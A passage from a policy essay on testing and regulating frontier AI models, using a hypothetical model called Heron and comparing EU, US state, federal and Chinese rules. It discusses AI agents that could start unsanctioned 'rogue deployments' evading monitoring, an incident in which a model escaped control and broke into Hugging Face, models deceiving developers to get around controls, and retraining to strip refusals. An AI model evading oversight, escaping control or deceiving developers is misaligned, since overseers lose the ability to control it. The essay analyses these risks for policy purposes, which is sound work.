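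The incident supports METR's warning, but a rule requiring tests before internal deployment would not have prevented it, because the harm happened during a test. Isolation and monitoring therefore have to be in place before the first dangerous exercise. Heron's developer could begin with exercises on a computer with no internet connection and add tools one at a time.

Outsiders can also examine internal use without waiting for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the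 means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the agents to become more capable of this within months.

METR had more freedom than when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol because the companies could not veto the public report. But any of them could have dropped out silently, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central to its conclusions. Its finding that the risk was limited is therefore less reassuring than the same finding from an evaluator that companies could not refuse.

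### Before release, with and without safeguards

By the weeks before launch, Heron's developer can test the model in two forms. Without safeguards, the test estimates what a criminal could do after getting past the protections or stealing the weights. With safeguards, it measures how well the protections work against the attacks that the testers thought of. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both results because each can mislead without the other. Combining them gives four cases:

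| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with public weights | Release may be safe, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | The company may be able to sell access, but has to protect the weights | The company should not release the model yet |

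Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They did not have versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They rewrote some of the questions as more openly dangerous requests and kept 39 of these. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent on the chemistry questions, but o1 complied with 10 to 15 per cent of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50 per cent.

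If a score of 60 per cent on the chemistry questions is too dangerous, o1 might be safe enough to sell through the company's own servers, but GPT-4o needs better safeguards first. A test of ability alone would not have shown this difference. If the limit is 80 per cent, both models pass, though GPT-4o's weak refusals are still a reason for concern about its successors. The experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a judgment of the models, because it used only 39 requests and chemistry questions measure danger indirectly.

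One objection is that a company needs only one convincing argument for safety. If Heron cannot help make a weapon, whether it refuses to try hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals anyway shows whether the same safeguards could protect a stronger model. Such testing seems worth a few days of work, though probably not a long delay to a clearly harmless model. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is attractive to thieves, so the developer has to restrict who can use it.

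Evaluators also have to wait for the final filter before testing the model with safeguards. If the developer changes the filter two days before launch, an earlier result may no longer apply. The UK institute had this problem with GPT-5.5.

### Publishing the weights

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. If somebody finds a way past Heron's safeguards three months later, the developer can fix the filter on its own servers that afternoon, but neither it nor a court can change or withdraw every downloaded copy.

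Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Bowen and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights are public, and found that retraining a model to stop refusing requests left its chemistry scores about the same. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore judge a model mainly by what it can do without safeguards.

The developer also has to allow for improvements that other people will make. Suppose Heron solves 40 per cent of the hacking exercises today, a model that solves 60 per cent is dangerous, and better tools add two points a month. Once published, Heron would become dangerous in ten months, even if nobody changed its weights. A company that plans to publish a model's weights could first sell access for six months and watch for problems.

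### After release

After release, a developer can learn things about a model that no affordable test would reveal. If Heron gives deadly advice in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an example. If users have 20 million conversations with Heron a day, about 20 of them will contain such advice, and the developer has to find them. In 2024 Anthropic described an affordable way to do this, in which a small model scans all the conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.

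Monitoring conversations still misses a lot. A user may ask Heron ten innocent-looking questions about laboratory work and do the dangerous part without help. When the harm appears in a hospital, perhaps nobody will connect it with Heron.

### When to test again

A developer can schedule tests by growth in training computation, by the calendar or by events. Suppose Heron trains at a steady rate for 65 days, and its developer tests a checkpoint at 10²⁴ operations and again at each fourfold increase. The tests fall around days 2, 7 and 29. The finished model has used 2.25 times as much computation as the last checkpoint tested, so it needs its own test before anyone uses it.

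A schedule based on computation suits the first stage of training, but it can miss improvements from better tools, which may need no training. Tests on fixed dates catch those improvements eventually, but if Heron is tested in January and April and connected to a code library in February, the developer may use a much more capable system for two months before testing it. The developer could avoid this delay by requiring a new test whenever it adds a tool, as well as for publication of the weights, a serious incident or an unexpectedly high score. This works only if someone notices the event and admits that it matters.

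Anthropic reports on risk both at regular intervals and when certain events occur. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misbehaviour or automated research, than any model it has analysed before. Anthropic still listed this version of its policy as current on 2 December 2026.

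The 30 days start when the company decides about the risk, not when the model is first used. If Anthropic decided on the first day of a six-week period of internal use, it would publish the analysis at least 12 days before the launch. If it took three weeks to decide, it could publish the analysis after the launch. It also doesn't have to publish the analysis before internal use, although the August report describes a separate internal review at that point. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report, with an argument that the model is safe, whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model.

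The regular reports can also be out of date when they appear, because they may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days earlier. The August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year before, but now seems "quite a while".

### A margin for a model that keeps improving

If a model improves between tests, the developer has to act before the score reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover all the improvement that could happen before new safeguards are ready, plus an allowance for weak elicitation:

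trigger score = dangerous score − (improvement per month × months until safeguards are ready) − allowance for weak elicitation

Suppose Heron becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 per cent of the hacking exercises, and it improves by four points a month. The developer tests every three months, needs two weeks to run the tests and six weeks to build new safeguards. If Heron only just stays below the trigger in one test, the safeguards will not be ready for another five months (3 + 0.5 + 1.5). With five points for weak elicitation, the trigger is:

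60 − (4 × 5) − 5 = 35 per cent

Testing every six months would lengthen the wait to eight months and lower the trigger to 23. Building the safeguards in advance would shorten the wait by six weeks, so the developer could raise the trigger by six points.

The margin fails if Heron improves faster than expected. Suppose it scores 34, just below the trigger, and then gains eight points a month. If the test also understated its ability by five points, Heron really started at 39 and will pass 60 in about 2.6 months, before the next test begins.

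Anthropic ran into this problem with the sixfold margin that it dropped in October 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. A precise margin would probably have given false comfort. Developers that cannot predict how fast models will improve can still test more often and prepare safeguards early, and both steps help whether improvement is fast or slow.

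### Do more tests mean worse tests?

Extra tests can delay a model's benefits. If Heron would save 300 lives a year through medical research, as assumed earlier, a two-week delay would lead to about 12 more deaths, and five such delays in a row would lead to about 58. A test that delays release is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Safeguards also reduce a model's benefits. Axios reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws in their own systems.

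Most of the delay is avoidable, because the tests don't have to follow one another. Forecasting can take place before the chips are ready, checkpoint tests can run while training continues, and testers can use the results to decide where to concentrate in the final weeks. But a developer may have good reason to stop training or internal use while it investigates an alarming result, and that can add weeks.

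Deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic's policy once required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A longer interval, though, requires a wider margin.

Outside testers often have even less time. In the three days that Apollo had with Astra, a tester could have run only two consecutive exercises as long as the 29-hour browser attack. A tester with enough computing power could run a hundred at once, but would have little time to study the results and design a better exercise.

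METR's assessment of four companies avoided some of this pressure because it was not tied to a release, and METR intends such assessments to happen periodically. No company had to hold back a product while METR worked, but for the same reason the assessment could not stop a release. A developer still needs the final version tested before launch. It could guarantee outside testers a minimum period, perhaps four weeks, starting on the day they receive that version. If the model arrived late, the developer would have to delay the launch rather than shorten the testing.

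## What do laws and government agreements require?

So far Heron's developer has had to follow only its own policy. Whether it must also follow government rules depends on where it sells Heron, how much computation it used and, in the US, how much money it makes. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model. Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow safety rules. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Congress has not passed any of the three bills before it.

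### Europe lets developers draw the tiers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Heron's training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that Heron will exceed the threshold, but can argue that Heron does not pose these risks.

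The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act sets no limit on risk. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. A company that does not sign the code has to convince the Commission that it complies with the Act some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

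Signatories have to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The requirement to assess manipulation has already had some effect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but its May 2026 document on how it meets legal requirements covers harmful manipulation.

For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, though it may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The developer must also explain which safeguards would make the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later improves or safeguards fail.

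Suppose Heron's developer defines its biology tiers by the share of graduates who complete a key laboratory step with the unprotected model:

- Tier 1, below 7 per cent: ordinary release
- Tier 2, from 7 to 10 per cent: a filter and tighter security
- Tier 3, above 10 per cent: no release until outsiders have tested the filter

Heron's result of 9 per cent would put it in tier 2. If the developer adds two percentage points to allow for weak elicitation, it must treat Heron's result as 11 per cent, which is in tier 3. It must then also define a fourth tier, because Heron has reached all the existing ones.

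If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and reassess the model or withhold it. The code requires measurable tiers, which is stricter than most companies' policies, since a phrase like "significantly help" is hard to measure. But the code lets the developer choose the boundaries between tiers. The developer could have started tier 3 at 30 per cent. The main check is that it must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

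### When Europe expects outsiders and updates

Signatories have to bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that went through the full process. A new frontier model usually would not qualify, but a small, cheap version of Heron might if it scored no higher than Heron on quick tests and the developer knew of no other reason for concern.

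The second exception applies when the developer looks early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no suitable evaluator. The developer must then count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in biology, where few groups can do the work. A developer that offered unattractive terms might also truthfully report that nobody had accepted them. The code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, whereas Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days.

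The developer must give the AI Office a report on Heron's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model. It must update the report whenever it has good reason to think its argument for safety no longer holds, such as after a serious incident or a discovery that its tests missed something. If the developer itself changes the model, say by connecting it to a code library, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models on sale, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

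The Act covers internal use only weakly. It mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market. One of its introductory notes excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own researchers might rely on this exclusion. The code does require lighter tests at set points during development, but a developer may have little reason to follow it for a model it never means to sell.

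Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's developer has a turnover of €80 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, nearly a fifth of its turnover. The developer does not need permission to launch Heron, but the Commission can later reject the level of risk the developer chose.

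### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later refinement, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Heron is too small to be covered, and so are most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Kaplan's figures.

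SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
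- evade the control of its developer or user

If a model's bad medical advice killed 2,000 people one at a time, the deaths would not meet this definition because they would not result from a "single incident".

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists a large developer's four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They cover risk from the developer's internal use of its models, a point on which California's law is clearer than Europe's.

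The developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escapes control and breaks into another company without hurting anybody can easily meet neither definition, which probably helps explain why the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

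SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds, tests, and safeguards, and decide whether to use outside evaluators. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments vague. If Heron were large enough for the law to apply, and its developer had promised extra safeguards once graduates' success rate rose by three points, the attorney general could use the test results to prove a breach. It would be much harder to prove a breach by a rival that had promised safeguards against "significant" help. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

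The California Legislature wrote in the act's findings that it wanted more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and they did in March 2026, bringing it close to California's law. The original act set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and some summaries still give that figure. The amended act uses California's definition, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The amendment also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so New York, like California, has no legal limit on risk.

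New York's deadlines and penalties are tougher. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports, including those on internal use, and can write further rules.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent and technically competent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state.

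The audit mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. An auditor could find that Heron's developer had ignored its three-point trigger, but would not have to decide whether three points was too many. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. That seems right for the duties to publish and report, but the laws do not set a common risk threshold, since each company still writes its own.

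### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check them. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

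In early December the companies set their first dates. Stan lists them:

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members review how well it is keeping to the accord |

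The auditors' task is to assess whether the controls are working, but the standard they should apply is less clear. Although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, their only commitment with a date is to minimum internal standards, which are due a month after the auditors are. An auditor who starts on January 1 may have no standards to check the company against until February, and after that may have only the company's own.

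The published commitments include even less about independence. Each company hires its own auditor. The published terms do not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from AI developers, require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers, or guarantee that the results will be made public. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety". That could mean testing models or just reading the company's records once a year.

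A company that misses a date set in the accord breaks no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law later. A functioning board committee would also be an improvement at any company that lacks one.

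The federal government also reviews some frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. It had still not published the framework in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders could not tell what results would worry the reviewers or how they would respond.

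### Three bills in Congress

All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), they differ in who has to act before a model goes on sale.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its current version relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models and contains no binding federal safety standards. The first version, in July, was a bipartisan bill led by the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Democrat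 Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a given amount of human oversight, which might rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman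 Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties, and emergency powers for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Suppose the regulator needs 60 days to decide whether Heron is safe. Under MONITOR, Heron stays off the market for those 60 days. Under FRONTIER, it could already be on sale while the regulator makes up its mind. If Heron is harmless and would save 300 lives a year through medical research, waiting costs about 49 lives. If Heron is dangerous and would cause 12,000 deaths a year, as in the bioterrorism estimate, waiting prevents about 1,970. Waiting is therefore the better policy when the chance that Heron is dangerous exceeds:

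300 ÷ 12,000 = 2.5 per cent

The 60-day length of the review does not affect the result, because a longer review raises both figures in proportion. But the result depends on whether the regulator can recognise a dangerous model at the end of the review. If it catches only half of the dangerous models, the required chance doubles to 5 per cent.

The systems also fail differently when the regulator has too few staff. A licensing office with a backlog delays every model, including harmless ones, and will soon be under pressure to approve them without proper review. If models can be released unless the regulator intervenes, an overworked office may let a dangerous one go on sale without anyone having decided to allow it. This second failure is harder to notice, so it would probably last longer.

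Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, it could release seven more models before the main rules applied.

### China and the international declarations

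China's binding rules mostly concern content. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice means getting approval before release. Under a national standard used in these reviews, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Testers also sample its other answers, and at least 90 per cent have to be acceptable.

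Unacceptable content includes discrimination, privacy violations and challenges to the political system. A government can set numerical pass marks like these when it can decide for itself which answers are wrong, but they give little indication of whether a model could help build a weapon. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The red lines published in Shanghai for severe dangers are voluntary.

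International agreements are even looser. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

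### The same four questions for each instrument

| Instrument | Which risks and models | What threshold | Who evaluates | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risks, four of them named; models above 10²⁵ operations or chosen by the Commission | Measurable tiers that the developer defines | Developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test too | During development, before release, after important changes, and usually every six months |
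| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident; models above 10²⁶ operations | The developer's own | Developer; outsiders optional | Before release; internal use about every three months |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | The developer's own | Developer; outsiders optional | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer's own | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | Before release; audits yearly from 2028 |
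| White House Accord | Hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and unintended access to systems; the signatories' frontier models | None stated | Internal team and an auditor that the company hires | During training and use; no date for finishing an audit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Catastrophic risk; largest developers and most advanced models | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Ongoing, with no general need for approval |
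| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Independent verification organisations | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release |
| Paris Call | Serious AI risks, as the signatories judge them | None | Outsiders "where appropriate" | No dates |
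| China's rules | Mainly forbidden content; services for the public | Pass marks for answers and refusals | Company, then the authorities | Before public release |

### What happens to a developer that goes too far?

In the US today, nobody outside the company sets the acceptable level of risk for a frontier model. The three state laws require developers to set their own level, and the accord does not require one. In Europe, the developer proposes a level and the Commission can object. Only the Chinese authorities set pass marks themselves, and those marks apply to content.

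A developer can therefore exceed a level of risk that most people would find intolerable without breaking American law, as long as it has followed its own framework, filed its reports and told the truth. SB 53 does make some vague promises legally binding. If the attorney general thought OpenAI had carried on with Astra too soon, a court might have to decide what the company's promise to "halt" development meant. But OpenAI wrote that promise and can change the wording in the next version of its framework.

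The penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and Europe's 3 per cent equals 11 days. If breaking a rule let the company launch a month early, even the European fine might be worth paying. The power to order the model's withdrawal is a much stronger deterrent, because it takes away the sales the company broke the rule to get.

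The maximum penalty may overstate the threat, since someone has to discover the violation first. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wanted a stronger federal law, but its criticism is fair because the attorney general has no routine way to test a model. The law's protections for employees who report problems may be its most useful enforcement tool, though staff may still hesitate to use them, given the dismissals at OpenAI.

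### Should the law set the level?

The case for letting developers set their own thresholds is mostly about speed and knowledge. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a legislature had written Cybench scores into law as a trigger in 2025, the trigger would have been nearly useless by mid-2026, when leading models could solve almost all of the problems. Developers can replace a test that has become too easy in a week. They also know things about their models that no legislator does, and while each sets its own thresholds, others can compare the results and copy the best.

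This is a good argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a statute doesn't have to include them. US aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure is in guidance that the regulator can revise. A law on AI could likewise state how much risk the public should bear, or who decides that, and leave the tests to an agency. But the agency would need better risk estimates than anyone has for biology. It might have to start with a list of observable abilities, such as completing a whole simulated attack, and revise it every few months.

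Developers also have reasons to choose too high a level of risk. Most of the people an epidemic would kill are not their customers, and a company that is stricter than its rivals may lose sales and staff to them. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it could not keep the risk low alone. A legal limit would apply to every company in the country, so careful companies would not lose sales and staff to less strict domestic rivals. The limit would not bind developers abroad, which weakens this argument, but the argument still holds because the leading models still come from a few American companies.

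Schiff made the political version of this case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), citing social media as an industry that Congress had wrongly left to regulate itself. The comparison is imperfect because social media's harms built up slowly and Congress had years to react.

A law that sets a poor standard can make things worse. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. The sponsors of SAFE AI try to avoid this problem by letting states go further than the federal government. Developers would then face several standards, but a weak federal standard would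 do less damage.

Instead of choosing a level, legislators could also make developers pay for the harm they cause, as SAFE AI would for unintended actions that a model takes against outsiders. In principle, a company that has to pay for every injury will balance safety and speed sensibly on its own. That should work fairly well for break-ins and fraud, where the damage is common and a large company can afford it. It works badly for an epidemic. If a court valued each of 100,000 deaths at $5 million, the bill would be $500 billion, and Heron's developer would go bankrupt long before paying it. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

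For the most severe dangers, someone must be able to block a release. The EU's approach, in which the developer proposes measurable tiers and a regulator can reject them, could be a reasonable start in the US too. It would be stronger if the developer needed the regulator's approval of the tiers before training ended, when nobody yet knew Heron's score and the launch date was still easy to move.
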